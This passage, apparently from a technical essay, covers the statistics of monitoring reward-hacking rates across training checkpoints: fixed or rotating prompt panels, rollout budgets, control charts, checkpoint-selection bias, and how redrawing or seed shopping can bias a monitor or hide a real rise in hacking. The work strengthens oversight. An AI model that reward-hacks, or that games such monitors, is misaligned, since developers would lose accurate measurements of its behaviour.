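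| Standard error of the change, 200 prompts | 1 rollout | 4 rollouts | 10 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even rise, fresh subsets | 3.0 points | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Even rise, panel | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| Concentrated rise, fresh subsets | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Concentrated rise, panel | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

In the concentrated case, extra rollouts on the affected prompts only repeat the first result. A developer can't distinguish the two cases with one rollout per prompt, but a few repeated rollouts at a late checkpoint would show which is closer to the truth.

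The reduction in variance also shrinks as the model moves away from its earlier behavior. Between two neighboring checkpoints with identical behavior at the base model's rates, the panel cuts the variance by 47%, which lowers the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.7. The cut is 25% over the whole rise, and 13% in the scenario where an old hack fades while a new one appears. The covariance can also turn negative, which makes the panel worse than fresh subsets. If training eliminated every old hack and the model began to hack 15% of the time on prompts where it previously didn't, the panel would do slightly worse, with a standard error of 3.0 points against 2.8 for fresh subsets. So a panel is most useful for detecting small changes from one checkpoint to the next, and less useful for measuring the total change over a run that has changed the model a lot.

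### Averages over many checkpoints

Fresh subsets estimate an average over checkpoints more precisely than a fixed panel does, because the covariance between checkpoints increases the variance of an average, whereas it reduces the variance of a change. Suppose a developer wants the mean hack rate over 50 checkpoints, perhaps to compare two training recipes, and the model stays at the base rates throughout. A fixed panel of 200 prompts gives a standard error of 1.1 points, while 50 fresh subsets of 200 give 0.23 points for the same number of rollouts. If the panel contains too many often-hacked prompts, they raise the estimate at all 50 checkpoints, whereas an unlucky fresh draw affects only one.

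Developers often smooth a noisy curve by averaging neighboring checkpoints, so this effect also applies to measuring trends. Suppose a developer compares the average of ten early checkpoints with the average of ten late ones, and rates are steady within each group. Fresh subsets estimate the rise with a standard error of 0.96 points, whether the rise is even or concentrated. The panel's standard error is 0.85 points for an even rise but 2.0 for a concentrated one. A developer who plans to smooth heavily therefore has little reason to prefer a panel for its precision.

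### Rotating panels

Labor statisticians need both kinds of estimate and have long used partial replacement to get them. Raymond Jessen analyzed samples taken on two occasions in 1942, and H. D. Patterson extended the theory to several occasions in 1950. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the monthly unemployment rate, interviews a household for four months, skips it for eight, and then interviews it for four more. Three quarters of each month's households were also in the previous month's sample, and half were in the sample a year earlier. The overlap is largest for the comparisons people make most often, with the previous month and with the same month a year earlier.

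If the two subsets share a fraction λ of their prompts, the covariance term becomes λ × C/n. In the example, keeping half the prompts gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the change, midway between the errors from reusing every prompt and from drawing a fresh subset. Suppose the developer divides 200 prompts into eight groups of 25 and replaces one group at each checkpoint. Neighboring checkpoints then share 175 prompts, but checkpoints eight or more apart share none, so after eight checkpoints the estimated rise since the start has as much error as it would with fresh subsets. Over 50 checkpoints, this schedule uses 1,425 of the 2,000 prompts.

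Survey agencies recover some precision with a *composite estimate*. They take the previous estimate, add the change among the units that stayed in the sample, and average the result with the level measured in the new sample. For two occasions with equal variances and the best choice of overlap, this reduces the variance of the current level estimate to (1 + √(1 − ρ²))/2 of its usual value, where ρ is the correlation between a unit's outcomes on the two occasions. At ρ = 0.9, the variance falls by 28%. With one rollout per prompt, ρ is only 0.47 in the example even if the model hasn't changed, and the variance falls by 6%. The composite estimate is hardly worth using in that case, though it becomes more useful with many rollouts per prompt.

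A developer can run a newly drawn prompt on a saved checkpoint, whereas a survey agency cannot go back and interview a new household as it was last March. If the developer has already run the base model on the whole pool, every prompt that rotates into the panel has a starting value. The developer can then measure how the model's behavior on that prompt has changed since the start, even if the prompt was not in earlier panels.

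Rotation is also an orderly way to replace old prompts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics phased in a redesigned household sample between April 2025 and July 2026, one rotation group per month, and expected a negligible effect on its published estimates. The same approach works well for prompts as long as the new ones come from the same pool as the old ones. If the pool has changed, gradual replacement turns a visible jump on the monitoring chart into a slope, which is worse because it looks like a trend.

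### More prompts or more rollouts

A developer with a larger budget can spend it on additional prompts or on repeated rollouts. For a panel, the variance of the change splits into

[D_Δ + (P(s) + P(t))/m] / n

where D_Δ is the variance across prompts of the change hᵢ(t) − hᵢ(s), P(s) and P(t) are the average within-prompt variances at the two checkpoints, and m is the number of rollouts per prompt. More prompts reduce both parts and more rollouts reduce only the second. For a fixed number of rollouts n × m, one rollout on as many prompts as possible is therefore always at least as good. Ten rollouts on 200 prompts give 0.85 points for an even rise and 2.0 for a concentrated one. One rollout on each of the 2,000 prompts gives 0.83 and 0.55.

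Repeated rollouts become worthwhile when each prompt has its own cost, such as building an elaborate test environment. If that cost equals c rollouts per checkpoint, the best number of rollouts per prompt is √(c × (P(s) + P(t))/D_Δ). An environment that costs as much as 100 rollouts, spread over 50 checkpoints, has c = 2. The formula then gives about 22 rollouts per prompt for the even rise and about one for the concentrated rise. The best number depends on a quantity the developer doesn't know before the run, which is a reason to lean toward more prompts.

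Miller turns the variance into a planning formula. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to detect a change with 80% probability, the change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In the example this is 7.4 points for the panel and 8.5 for fresh subsets, with one rollout per prompt. Miller also works through a case with 198 questions whose difficulty is spread uniformly, where going from one rollout to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 because the text mistakenly uses a between-question variance of 1/9, while its assumptions give 1/12.) The first few extra rollouts provide most of the gain. For a single model's average on such questions, a second rollout cuts the variance by a third, six rollouts cut it by 5/9, and no number of rollouts can cut it by more than two thirds.

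Repeated rollouts look more useful in noise measurements from capability benchmarks than they do in the concentrated case. Wang compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. In one case, Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per problem. It rose to 3.5 after averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, which was enough to settle which run was better. However, these data all measure correct answers, and hacking may behave differently. A model that discovers an exploit in one family of tasks may then use it there nearly every time, which is the concentrated case.

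Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choices are) to smooth the curve with less compute. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found the same trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what programs do. Data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the total was about the same. A monitor run at low temperature would also measure the hack rate at a setting that isn't used in training or deployment.

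Developers can also apply Neyman allocation to individual prompts, instead of giving each one the same number of rollouts. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) run a short uniform pilot on every task and estimate each task's variance with a statistical model that pools information across tasks. They use these estimates to assign the remaining rollouts, with at least one for every task. They tested this on 18 benchmark groups and six models, using 8.7 million stored responses. Compared with equal division, the variance fell on average by 12.8% at 8 rollouts per task and by 33.6% at 64. After counting the time spent waiting for the pilot, they found a clear practical benefit only at 16 or more rollouts per task.

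Few monitors run 16 rollouts per prompt at every checkpoint. The method also takes the set of tasks as given, so it does not reduce the data noise. In the 2,000-prompt example, knowing every prompt's hack rate exactly could cut the prediction variance by up to 85% at the start but by only about 4% at the later checkpoint, where hacking has spread and most prompts have become about equally unpredictable. The method seems better suited to measuring a few important checkpoints carefully than to routine tracking.

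### Panel wear

*The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* shows that measured unemployment in the Current Population Survey, a labor survey, depends on how many times a household has been interviewed, although each rotation group should be nationally representative. The gap between groups has widened considerably, mainly because people increasingly report looking for work in their early interviews but not in later ones.

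A checkpoint has no memory of earlier tests, so a panel of prompts cannot wear out in quite this way, but it can wear out through training or the developers' decisions. Panel prompts may get into the training data, for instance if somebody adds the most interesting failures to the next batch of training tasks, or if a filter for test material misses lightly edited copies. Training might then suppress hacking on those 200 prompts but not on the other 1,800, so the panel would show an improvement that the rest of the pool doesn't.

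Even if the panel never leaks, a team that changes the reward, a filter or a learning rate and keeps whichever version scores best on the panel is partly selecting for luck. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how large this effect can be when a developer picks a checkpoint. They took 75 completed fine-tuning runs, each with between 10 and 31 checkpoints, and split the test questions in half at random, 200 times per run. They picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half. It beat the run's final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from choosing and scoring the checkpoint on the same questions. The study covers one choice per run, whereas a team that adjusts its training week after week against the same panel makes many.

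The remedy is to draw a second random subset before the run as a reserve, keep it away from anyone who tunes the training, and run it at a few scheduled checkpoints. If the panel has not become biased, the two subsets should agree up to random error. At the later hack rate, the gap between two subsets of 200 has a standard error of 3.6 points, so this check catches a large bias but will miss one of two or three points unless the reserve is larger or gets several rollouts per prompt. A rotating panel allows a similar check without a reserve, since the developer can compare each round's new prompts with the oldest ones on the same checkpoint. A sealed reserve is still worth keeping for the final measurement, because nobody has used it to make decisions.

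### Fifty looks at one curve

Suppose the developer tests at every checkpoint whether the hack rate differs from the starting rate, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. If the model never changes and the 50 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. In practice the tests share a baseline, so their false alarms tend to occur together. This lowers the chance to about 62% if the developer measured the baseline with no more rollouts than any other checkpoint.

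This assumes correct standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that far off, a nominal 5% test gives a false alarm 24% to 43% of the time each time it is run. As a safeguard, the paper's method includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. A developer can easily do the same by running the panel twice on the base model and checking whether the difference is as small as the formula predicts.

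The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each of 50 tests then uses a 0.1% level, and the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.29. In the example, the smallest rise that the panel detects with 80% probability goes from 7.4 points to 10.9. Comparing every checkpoint with every other would require a far stricter level, since 50 checkpoints make 1,225 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) addresses this problem for several language models on one benchmark. It uses a single statistical model of the scores to account for the pairing, and it corrects for multiple comparisons. A monitoring team can avoid most of the problem by deciding in advance which comparisons matter.

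*Sequential tests* let the developer check the results at any time. In a version that goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1940s, the developer tracks a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a raised hack rate explains the data than the starting rate does. If rollouts are independent and the rate has not risen, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20. Fresh subsets fit the independence assumption better than a panel does. But the test suits a rate that was high from the beginning, while monitoring has to detect a rate that changes during training. Suppose the hack rate stays at 5.4% for ten checkpoints of 200 rollouts each, then jumps to 15.7%. The earlier checkpoints provide so much evidence for 5.4% that the ratio would need about eight more checkpoints to reach 20.

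*Control charts*, which Walter Shewhart introduced for factory production in the 1920s, are designed to detect changes that begin partway through a series of measurements. The basic chart raises an alarm when a point lies more than three standard errors above the baseline. Over 50 checkpoints of an unchanged model, the probability of a false alarm is about 6.5%. The chart catches large jumps at once but detects slow drift very late. A lasting rise of one standard error, which is 1.2 points for the panel at the base rates, takes 44 checkpoints to detect on average. A *cumulative sum chart* adds up each checkpoint's excess over the baseline, minus a small allowance, and resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative, so that a long quiet period doesn't mask a later rise. With an allowance of half a standard error and an alarm at five standard errors, it has about the same false alarm rate and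 detects the same rise in about 10 checkpoints.

A cumulative chart also accumulates any error in its baseline, so the developer should first run perhaps 20 rollouts of each panel prompt on the base model. After an alarm on any type of chart, it makes sense to run a fresh random subset and act on that result, because chance alone will rarely produce the same rise in both the panel and the fresh subset.

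### Choosing a checkpoint by its score

The lowest reading on a monitoring curve tends to understate that checkpoint's true hack rate. Suppose all 50 checkpoints have a true rate of 5.4%. On a typical panel of 200 prompts with one rollout per prompt, the lowest of the 50 readings will be around 3%. A developer who ships that checkpoint and reports its reading has understated the rate by almost half, and the model is no better than the other 49.

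Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes making this mistake with accuracy scores. He was training a small model to answer questions by searching, and at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. At that size, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions per dataset, the same model scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and the order of neighboring checkpoints changed. Still, the training variant that looked best on the small tests remained the best on the larger ones. Even with 500 questions per dataset, two sets of results gave the same model averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a gap that is probably too large to be sampling error. Verma leaves the discrepancy unresolved but suspects differences in the test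 setup, such as how the program extracts answers.

Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing checkpoints, arguing that the margin of error is then 4.4 points, so a 5-point gap becomes visible. That margin is for a single score. It holds for the difference between two checkpoints only if both answer the same questions, because the difference then has about the same standard error as one score, by Wang's rule of thumb. Even then, a true 5-point gap would be statistically significant at the 5% level only about 60% of the time.

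More validation data helps only modestly when the checkpoints are close together. In 60 of the mathematical fine-tuning runs, Chang and colleagues chose a checkpoint by its accuracy on 32 validation examples, then on the full set of about 310, and measured each choice on separate questions. Using the full set improved the chosen checkpoint's score by 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.56. Compared with keeping the last checkpoint, the gain was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. When they repeated the test on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, going from 32 questions to 1,024 improved the score by 0.87 points, but there was again no clear advantage over the last checkpoint.

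Accuracy tends to change slowly near the end of a fine-tuning run, but hack rates can jump, so a small panel may well be enough to tell whether a checkpoint came before or after an exploit appeared. Among checkpoints on the same side of the jump, luck mostly determines which has the lowest measured hack rate. A developer who chooses a checkpoint from the curve should test it again on prompts that weren't used to choose it, and report the hack rate from that second test.

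## Theory: redrawing a subset until it looks right

Luck can also affect the results before the run starts, if a developer chooses among random subsets. A subset of 200 from the 2,000-prompt example will contain 6 of the often-hacked prompts on average, but about one draw in eight contains fewer than 3 or more than 9. Changing the random seed takes a second, so a developer who gets such a draw will naturally want to try another. Whether redrawing does harm depends on what the developer looks at and when they stop.

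Three practices look almost identical in code, since each is a loop over seeds:

- *Rule-based redrawing*: the developer writes down an acceptance rule before the first draw, uses only base-model data in it, and keeps the first subset that passes.
- *Seed shopping*: the developer tries a number of seeds with no rule and keeps the closest match to the pool, or whichever starting value looks best.
- *Hindsight selection*: the developer picks the seed after seeing results from later checkpoints.

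Redrawing a subset until it meets a stated rule is legitimate and has decades of theory behind it. Trying random seeds until the subset looks right can bias the start of the curve, and choosing the subset after seeing the later results can bias the whole trend.

### Redrawing under a fixed rule

Survey statisticians call rule-based redrawing *rejective sampling*. According to *A Procedure for Estimating the Variance of the Population Mean* (Stefan and Hidiroglou, 2020), Jaroslav Hájek introduced it in 1964, drawing units independently and discarding any sample that contained the same unit twice. *Some design properties of a rejective sampling procedure* (Fuller, 2009) studies a more general version, which rejects a sample unless its averages on some known variables are close to the population's. Experimenters do the same when they divide subjects into treatment and control groups, and call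 it *rerandomization*. Morgan and Rubin (2012) gave it a formal theory. *Rejective Sampling, Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment in Survey Experiments* (Yang, Qu and Li, 2021) treats the two methods as counterparts and combines them in one design, so results about one usually carry over to the other.

For a monitor, the procedure would be:

1. Run the base model on the whole pool and record each prompt's hack rate.
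2. Write down the rule, for instance that the subset's average base hack rate must be within 0.14 points of the pool's 5.4%. About one draw in ten passes.
3. Draw 200 prompts at random.
4. Keep them if they pass. Otherwise go back to step 3.

Compared with a single random draw, this lowers the variance of the estimate by a fraction

(1 − v) × R²

R² is the squared correlation across prompts between the matching variable and the outcome at the checkpoint of interest. The factor v is the share of the variance in the subset's matching average that remains after the rejections. Morgan and Rubin derived the formula for experiments, and Yang and Ding (2024) derived it for samples in *Two-phase rejective sampling and its asymptotic properties*.

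With one matching variable and one draw in ten accepted, v is about 0.005, so the developer gets nearly all of R². With ten matching variables and the same acceptance rate, v is 0.38. Accepting only one draw in a thousand lowers v to 0.12. Adding variables can raise R² but makes each one harder to match.

Li, Ding and Rubin (2016), in *Asymptotic Theory of Rerandomization in Treatment-Control Experiments*, show why R² limits the gain. The estimate's error has one part that depends linearly on the matching variables and another part unrelated to them. Rejecting bad matches shrinks the first and leaves the second as it was. In monitoring, R² falls as training changes the model:

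| Behavior at the checkpoint | R² | Standard error, one random draw | Standard error, rule-based redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the base model | 0.47 | 1.60 points | 1.17 |
| Later, as in the example (15.7%) | 0.16 | 2.57 | 2.35 |
| Later, if an old hack fades (12.7%) | 0.04 | 2.35 | 2.31 |
| 15.7%, unrelated to base behavior | 0 | 2.57 | 2.57 |

These figures apply when the developer knows each prompt's base hack rate accurately. With a single screening rollout per prompt, the matching variable is noisy, and the first two R² values drop to 0.22 and 0.08.

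### The same design as stratification

The standard errors of 1.17 and 2.35 match those from proportional allocation in the same example because, in the simplest case, rule-based redrawing is proportional stratification.

Suppose that A of the N prompts in the pool hacked at screening, and that the developer redraws until the subset of n contains exactly a = n × A/N of them (assume this is a whole number). A simple random draw gives every subset of size n the same probability. Throwing away the subsets that fail doesn't favor any of those that pass, so each passing subset is still as likely as any other. Writing C(A, a) for the number of ways to choose a prompts out of A, there are C(A, a) × C(N − A, n − a) passing subsets, and the probability of getting any particular one is

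1 / [C(A, a) × C(N − A, n − a)]

Suppose the developer stratifies instead, drawing a prompts at random from the A hackers and, separately, n − a from the rest. Each possible subset then has probability 1/C(A, a) times 1/C(N − A, n − a), the same as with redrawing. The two procedures therefore have the same inclusion probabilities and variance, and both are unbiased. The argument works for any number of strata.

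Morgan and Rubin make the same observation about experiments, and add that redrawing is the inefficient way to do it. In the example, about one draw in 12 contains exactly 30 of the 300 prompts on which the model hacked at least sometimes. Matching all three strata exactly, with 170, 24 and 6 prompts, takes about 60 draws on average. A computer does this almost instantly, but stratified sampling needs only one draw and leaves no loop in the code for anyone to misuse.

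### Unequal inclusion probabilities

Matching exact counts gives every prompt the same inclusion probability, but matching averages generally doesn't. The inclusion probability of prompt i becomes

πᵢ = (n/N) × P(a draw passes, given that it contains i) / P(a draw passes)

A prompt with an extreme value pulls the subset's average toward itself. Draws that contain it usually fail more often, because the other prompts in the draw have to offset it. For example, if a pool has three prompts with base hack rates of 0%, 50% and 100%, and the subset has only one prompt, the developer always picks the middle prompt because it is the only one that matches the pool's average. Morgan and Rubin give a similar example with three subjects and unequal groups, where the estimated effect is always 1/2 although the true effect is 1/3.

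*Examining some aspects of balanced sampling in surveys* (Chauvet, Haziza and Lesage, 2016) measured the resulting bias in simulations. The simulations used 18 artificial populations of 500 units. The matching variable was normally distributed, normal with four large outliers, or lognormal (most values small and a few very large), and it was related to the outcome in one of six ways. The researchers set the limits so that about 90% of samples failed, and estimated the population total without correcting for the changed inclusion probabilities.

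The bias was largest when the matching variable was lognormal and the outcome grew exponentially with it. In that case, the estimate was on average 74% too low with samples of 25 and 35% too low with samples of 50. When the matching variable was normally distributed, the bias was at most 5%, even with samples of 25. There was practically no bias when the outcome depended linearly on the matching variable.

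Even in the worst case, the biased estimate was usually closer to the truth than the estimate from a simple random sample, and its mean squared error was less than a third as large. A few huge units made up much of the total, so estimates from simple random samples of 25 varied greatly depending on whether the sample included one. The biased estimate might satisfy someone who only wants a small average error, but it should worry a developer watching for misbehavior, because the bias comes from leaving out the most extreme cases.

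Chauvet and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by estimating the true inclusion probabilities from 500,000 simulated draws and weighting each unit accordingly. In the worst case, this removed nearly all of the bias but raised the estimate's standard deviation from 1.65 to 7.03 times the true total.

A hack is a yes-or-no outcome, which limits how much a single prompt can affect the estimate. In the simulations with such outcomes, the bias was at most 3% of the total with samples of 25. In the 2,000-prompt example, an approximation like the one in their paper suggests that matching on the average base hack rate would change inclusion probabilities by about 1% of their value, so the bias would be far smaller than the random error. The bias becomes a concern if the subset is small, the limits are tight, and the developer also matches on variables with long tails, such as prompt length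 or the number of tool calls.

Yang and Ding warn that tight limits also leave fewer unusual units for unplanned analyses. They suggest accepting one draw in a thousand if the population average is all that matters, but a developer who later wants to know how the model behaves on very long tasks may find few in the panel.

If the developer keeps tightening the limits, eventually only the best match passes. Jerzak and Goldstein (2023), in *Degrees of Randomness in Rerandomization Procedures*, describe deterministic assignment as this extreme case of redrawing. The developer then has the best possible match on the base model, but randomness no longer protects against mismatches on anything else. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, analyzed this trade-off for experimenters who have to convince a skeptical audience. They found that the worst-case guarantee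 weakens very slowly as the number of redraws grows, but redrawing until the balance is perfect destroys it, even in large experiments.

A simple bound shows why a few redraws are fairly harmless. Suppose that a random subset has a 0.3% chance of being more than three standard errors off at some future checkpoint. If the developer draws 20 subsets and keeps one, the kept subset can be that far off only if at least one of the 20 is, so the chance is at most 20 × 0.3% = 6%, whatever the selection criterion. With a million draws, the bound is useless. Banerjee and colleagues therefore consider it safer to aim for a fixed quantile, such as the best of 100 draws, than for an absolute level of balance, which might take any number of draws to reach.

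### Keeping the best of twenty seeds

Suppose the developer has one screening rollout for every prompt in the pool. They try 20 seeds, compute each subset's hack rate from the screening results, and keep the subset with the lowest rate so that the chart starts at a reassuring level. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The standard error for 200 prompts is 1.60 points, so the chosen subset's hack rate is about 3.0 points too low, at 2.4% instead of 5.4%.

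Data noise makes up 0.0238 of the total variance of 0.0511, or 47%. That share of the shortfall persists because the chosen subset contains fewer of the prompts that the base model tends to hack. The other 53% came from lucky rollouts. On fresh rollouts, the subset's hack rate is about 5.4 − 0.47 × 3.0 = 4.0%. If the screening result is the first point on the chart, the next will be about 1.6 percentage points higher even if the model hasn't changed. This is regression to the mean again, now caused by selecting a whole subset.

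The same calculation gives the results for the highest of 20 seeds:

| Seed | Screening result | Fresh rollouts, same model | Later checkpoint | Apparent rise from screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 20 | 2.4% | 4.0% | 14.4% | 12.0 points |
| First one drawn | 5.4% | 5.4% | 15.7% | 10.3 |
| Highest of 20 | 8.4% | 6.8% | 17.0% | 8.6 |

All entries are averages calculated with the normal approximation. The distribution of small counts is skewed, so an exact binomial calculation gives a slightly weaker effect for the lowest seed, with 2.7% at screening and 4.1% on fresh rollouts.

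Choosing a high seed is the more dangerous mistake for a monitor. If the model doesn't change, the curve starts at 8.4% and falls to 6.8%. A real increase of 1.6 points, from 5.4% to 7.0% in the pool, would cancel this fall, so the chart would be flat even though the model hacked 30% more often. A developer might cause this unintentionally by preferring a seed with many hacks because it gives them more examples to read.

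Using more screening rollouts shrinks the false rise but makes the chosen subset less representative of the pool. With four rollouts per prompt, the lowest of 20 seeds has a rate of 3.1% at screening and 3.6% on fresh rollouts, a false rise of only half a point. But the subset's rate on fresh rollouts is further from the pool's 5.4% than with fewer rollouts, because the developer is now selecting more on real differences between prompts and less on luck. Taking the baseline from fresh rollouts removes the false rise but doesn't make the subset more representative.

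Keeping the seed whose hack rate is *closest* to the pool's does much less harm. It causes no false rise on average, since the chosen subset is as likely to be slightly high as slightly low. But the match looks better than it is. Even if the subset agrees exactly with the pool on one screening rollout per prompt, its hack rate on fresh rollouts still has a standard error of 1.41 points, compared with 1.60 for an unmatched subset. At the later checkpoint, the standard error is 2.47 points with matching and 2.57 without.

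Trying several seeds and keeping the closest subset is a proper design if the developer fixes the number of seeds and the measure of closeness beforehand. Wang and Li (2023), in *Asymptotic Theory of the Best-Choice Rerandomization using the Mahalanobis Distance*, worked out the theory for experiments. The reduction in variance has the same form as when redrawing until the distance falls below a fixed limit. It grows with both R² and the number of draws, but the number of draws must not be too large for the sample size. With one matching variable, 20 draws achieve over 99% of the possible reduction, so there is little reason to try thousands of seeds.

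### Choosing a seed after the run

Hindsight selection usually happens when somebody already has results for the whole pool, or for several subsets, at several checkpoints. They may want a small panel that "shows the trend clearly", or a figure for a report. In the example, the panel's measured change has a standard error of 2.6 points around the true rise of 10.3. Among 20 seeds, the smallest measured rise therefore averages about 5.4 points and the largest about 15.2. Both subsets were drawn at random from the same pool and run on the same two checkpoints.

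If the model hasn't changed, the changes measured across the 20 seeds range on average from a fall of 3.1 points to a rise of 3.1. Each seed has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" change, so the chance that at least one does is about 64% if the subsets are roughly independent.

Base-model data can't correct this, because the selection depended on the outcomes the subset is meant to measure. Rule-based redrawing depends only on information the developer still has. Zhang and Johansson (2019) rely on this difference in *A Comparison of Methods of Inference in Randomized Experiments*. An analysis that conditions on the matching variables remains valid after rerandomization, because the assignment depended on those variables and not on the outcomes.

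Choosing a subset in hindsight also makes validation circular. If a developer tries a thousand seeds to find a subset that follows the pool over one training run, at least one subset will follow it closely, mostly because of the search. A fair test checks that subset against the pool on a different run.

### What a perfect match leaves out

In the concentrated rise, the model learns to hack 170 of the 1,700 never-hacked prompts every time. A random subset of 200 contains 17 of these 170 prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 3.74. If the subset exactly matches the pool on the base model, with 170, 24 and 6 prompts from the three strata, the average is still 17 and the standard deviation falls only to 3.71. Matching makes almost no difference because the base model behaved the same way on the 170 vulnerable prompts as on the other 1,530.

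Any subset accepted by matching will agree with the pool at the start of training, so that agreement isn't evidence that the draw was good.

The usual error bars are wrong after redrawing, and whether they are too wide or too narrow depends on the practice. After rule-based redrawing, they are too wide. The formula √(p × (1 − p)/n) doesn't account for the matching, so it gives 1.60 points at the start of the example when the true standard error is 1.17. The error is also no longer exactly normally distributed. Li and colleagues show that it is the sum of a normal variable and a truncated one, because the rule rejects bad matches. For experiments, Morgan and Rubin recommend a randomization test, which repeats the assignment many times *under the same rule* to see how much results vary by chance. A monitoring team can similarly apply its rule thousands of times to the base-model results, which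 cover the whole pool, and measure the spread of the estimates without new rollouts. The spread will be larger at later checkpoints because R² is lower.

Redrawing a subset with new seeds until it gives a low or high value puts the error bars in the wrong place. For example, an estimate of 2.4% from 200 prompts has a nominal 95% interval from about 0.3% to 4.5%, which excludes the true rate of 5.4%.

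### The case for throwing away a bad draw

There is a serious argument for redrawing. As Zhang and Johansson point out, an unbiased method can still give a badly wrong estimate after one unlucky allocation, and a developer who keeps the same panel relies on a single draw for the whole run.

William Gosset, the brewery statistician who published as "Student", thought it "pedantic" to go ahead with an arrangement already known to be misleading. Ronald Fisher, a leading advocate of randomization, apparently agreed. According to Morgan and Rubin, William Cochran once asked Fisher what to do about a badly unbalanced allocation, and remembered him replying, "Of course, if the experiment had not been started, I would rerandomize."

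The argument is right about bad draws, but it justifies discarding one only for a reason the developer can state from base-model data, and the design could usually have accounted for that reason. When Rubin raised the same problem with Cochran, Cochran first asked why Rubin hadn't blocked on the variable (*blocking* is the experimenters' word for stratifying). If too many often-hacked prompts would make a draw unacceptable, the developer should make them a stratum. After a draw, the developer can still use post-stratification, which gives the surplus prompts less weight without discarding anything.

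Morgan and Rubin note that nearly all published objections to rerandomization concern *ad hoc* redrawing, without a rule fixed beforehand. The exception is the objection about the usual error bars. Ad hoc decisions are also likely to be biased, because people inspect a surprising draw more closely than one they like. A developer who hopes for a low hack rate will find more reasons to reject draws with high rates, which is a mild form of seed shopping.

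Redrawing is most useful when there are too many variables to stratify on, or when the variables are continuous. Morgan and Rubin recommend combining the methods: stratify on the most important variables and redraw to balance the rest. A developer could stratify on base hack frequency and task family, then redraw within this design until average prompt length and honest success rate are close to the pool's. (The cube method, which survey agencies use, balances several averages while keeping the inclusion probabilities fixed.)

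The practical evidence favors stratifying where possible. *In pursuit of balance*, a study of field experiments in development economics, compared the methods in simulations and found that they performed similarly with 300 or more subjects. In smaller samples, and for outcomes that change little over time, stratification and matching in pairs did better than the commonly used redrawing methods. A panel of 200 prompts is small enough that the choice could matter, especially early in training, when hack rates still resemble those of the base model.

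### Adjusting by regression

The developer can also leave the draw alone and correct for its imbalance afterwards. Let x be a prompt's base hack rate. The *regression estimator* is

Ĥ(t) = subset's hack rate at t + slope × (pool's average x − subset's average x)

with the slope estimated from the drawn prompts at checkpoint t. Suppose the panel's prompts have an average base rate of 4.0% instead of 5.4%, and the panel reads 14.4% at the later checkpoint. The slope in the example is about 0.96, so the adjusted estimate is 14.4 + 0.96 × 1.4 ≈ 15.7%. The difference estimator from the earlier discussion of weighting is the special case with a slope of 1.

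Fuller proved that in large samples the regression estimator has the same mean and variance whether or not the statistician rejected unbalanced samples. Yang and Ding add that, with tight limits on imbalance, the plain average after redrawing is about as precise as the regression estimator. Redrawing and regression are therefore two ways to get the same gain in precision, and using both adds almost nothing when the sample is large.

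In *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?*, Ribeiro Junior and Branson (2025) reviewed this question for experiments and ran their own simulations. They found that redrawing still made adjusted estimates somewhat more precise, especially in small samples. It also made different methods of analysis agree more closely, which leaves less room to pick the one that gives the desired answer. In the simulations by Chauvet and colleagues, however, Fuller's estimator had practically the same bias as the plain average, because rejecting 90% of samples left hardly any imbalance for the regression to correct.

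Regression can correct much of the bias from seed shopping if the developer selected only on base-model results and still has them. The lowest of the 20 seeds reads 2.4% at screening, 3.0 points below the full pool, and 14.4% later. A regression on the single screening outcomes has a slope of about 0.44, because one rollout is a noisy measure of a prompt's tendency to hack. The adjustment therefore adds 0.44 × 3.0 = 1.3 points and recovers 15.7%. The difference estimator would add the full 3.0 points and give 17.4%, because it treats lucky rollouts as real differences between prompts. Regression cannot correct hindsight selection in this way.

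### Putting the seed on record

For most monitors, the simplest safe choice is to stratify, draw once, and adjust for any other variable that has a large imbalance. But nobody can tell afterwards whether the developer drew only once. A seed of 7 could be the first seed they tried or the hundredth. *In pursuit of balance* found that many papers on field experiments did not describe their randomization in detail, so outsiders often have no way to check.

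The developer can avoid most of this problem by making a short record before the first draw. It should contain the prompts in the pool, the strata, the code that draws the subset, the seed, and any acceptance rule. The seed should come from a convention that leaves no choice, such as always using 0 for the first panel and 1 for its replacement. The developer can commit the record to version control before running the base model on the drawn prompts again.

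If researchers do redraw the subset, the code should log how many draws it took, because the possible distortion grows with that number. The lowest starting value among 5 draws is on average 1.16 standard errors too low, compared with 1.87 for 20 draws and 2.51 for 100. Without the count, a reader can't judge how much of a low starting value selection could explain, and so can't rely on the nominal error bars.

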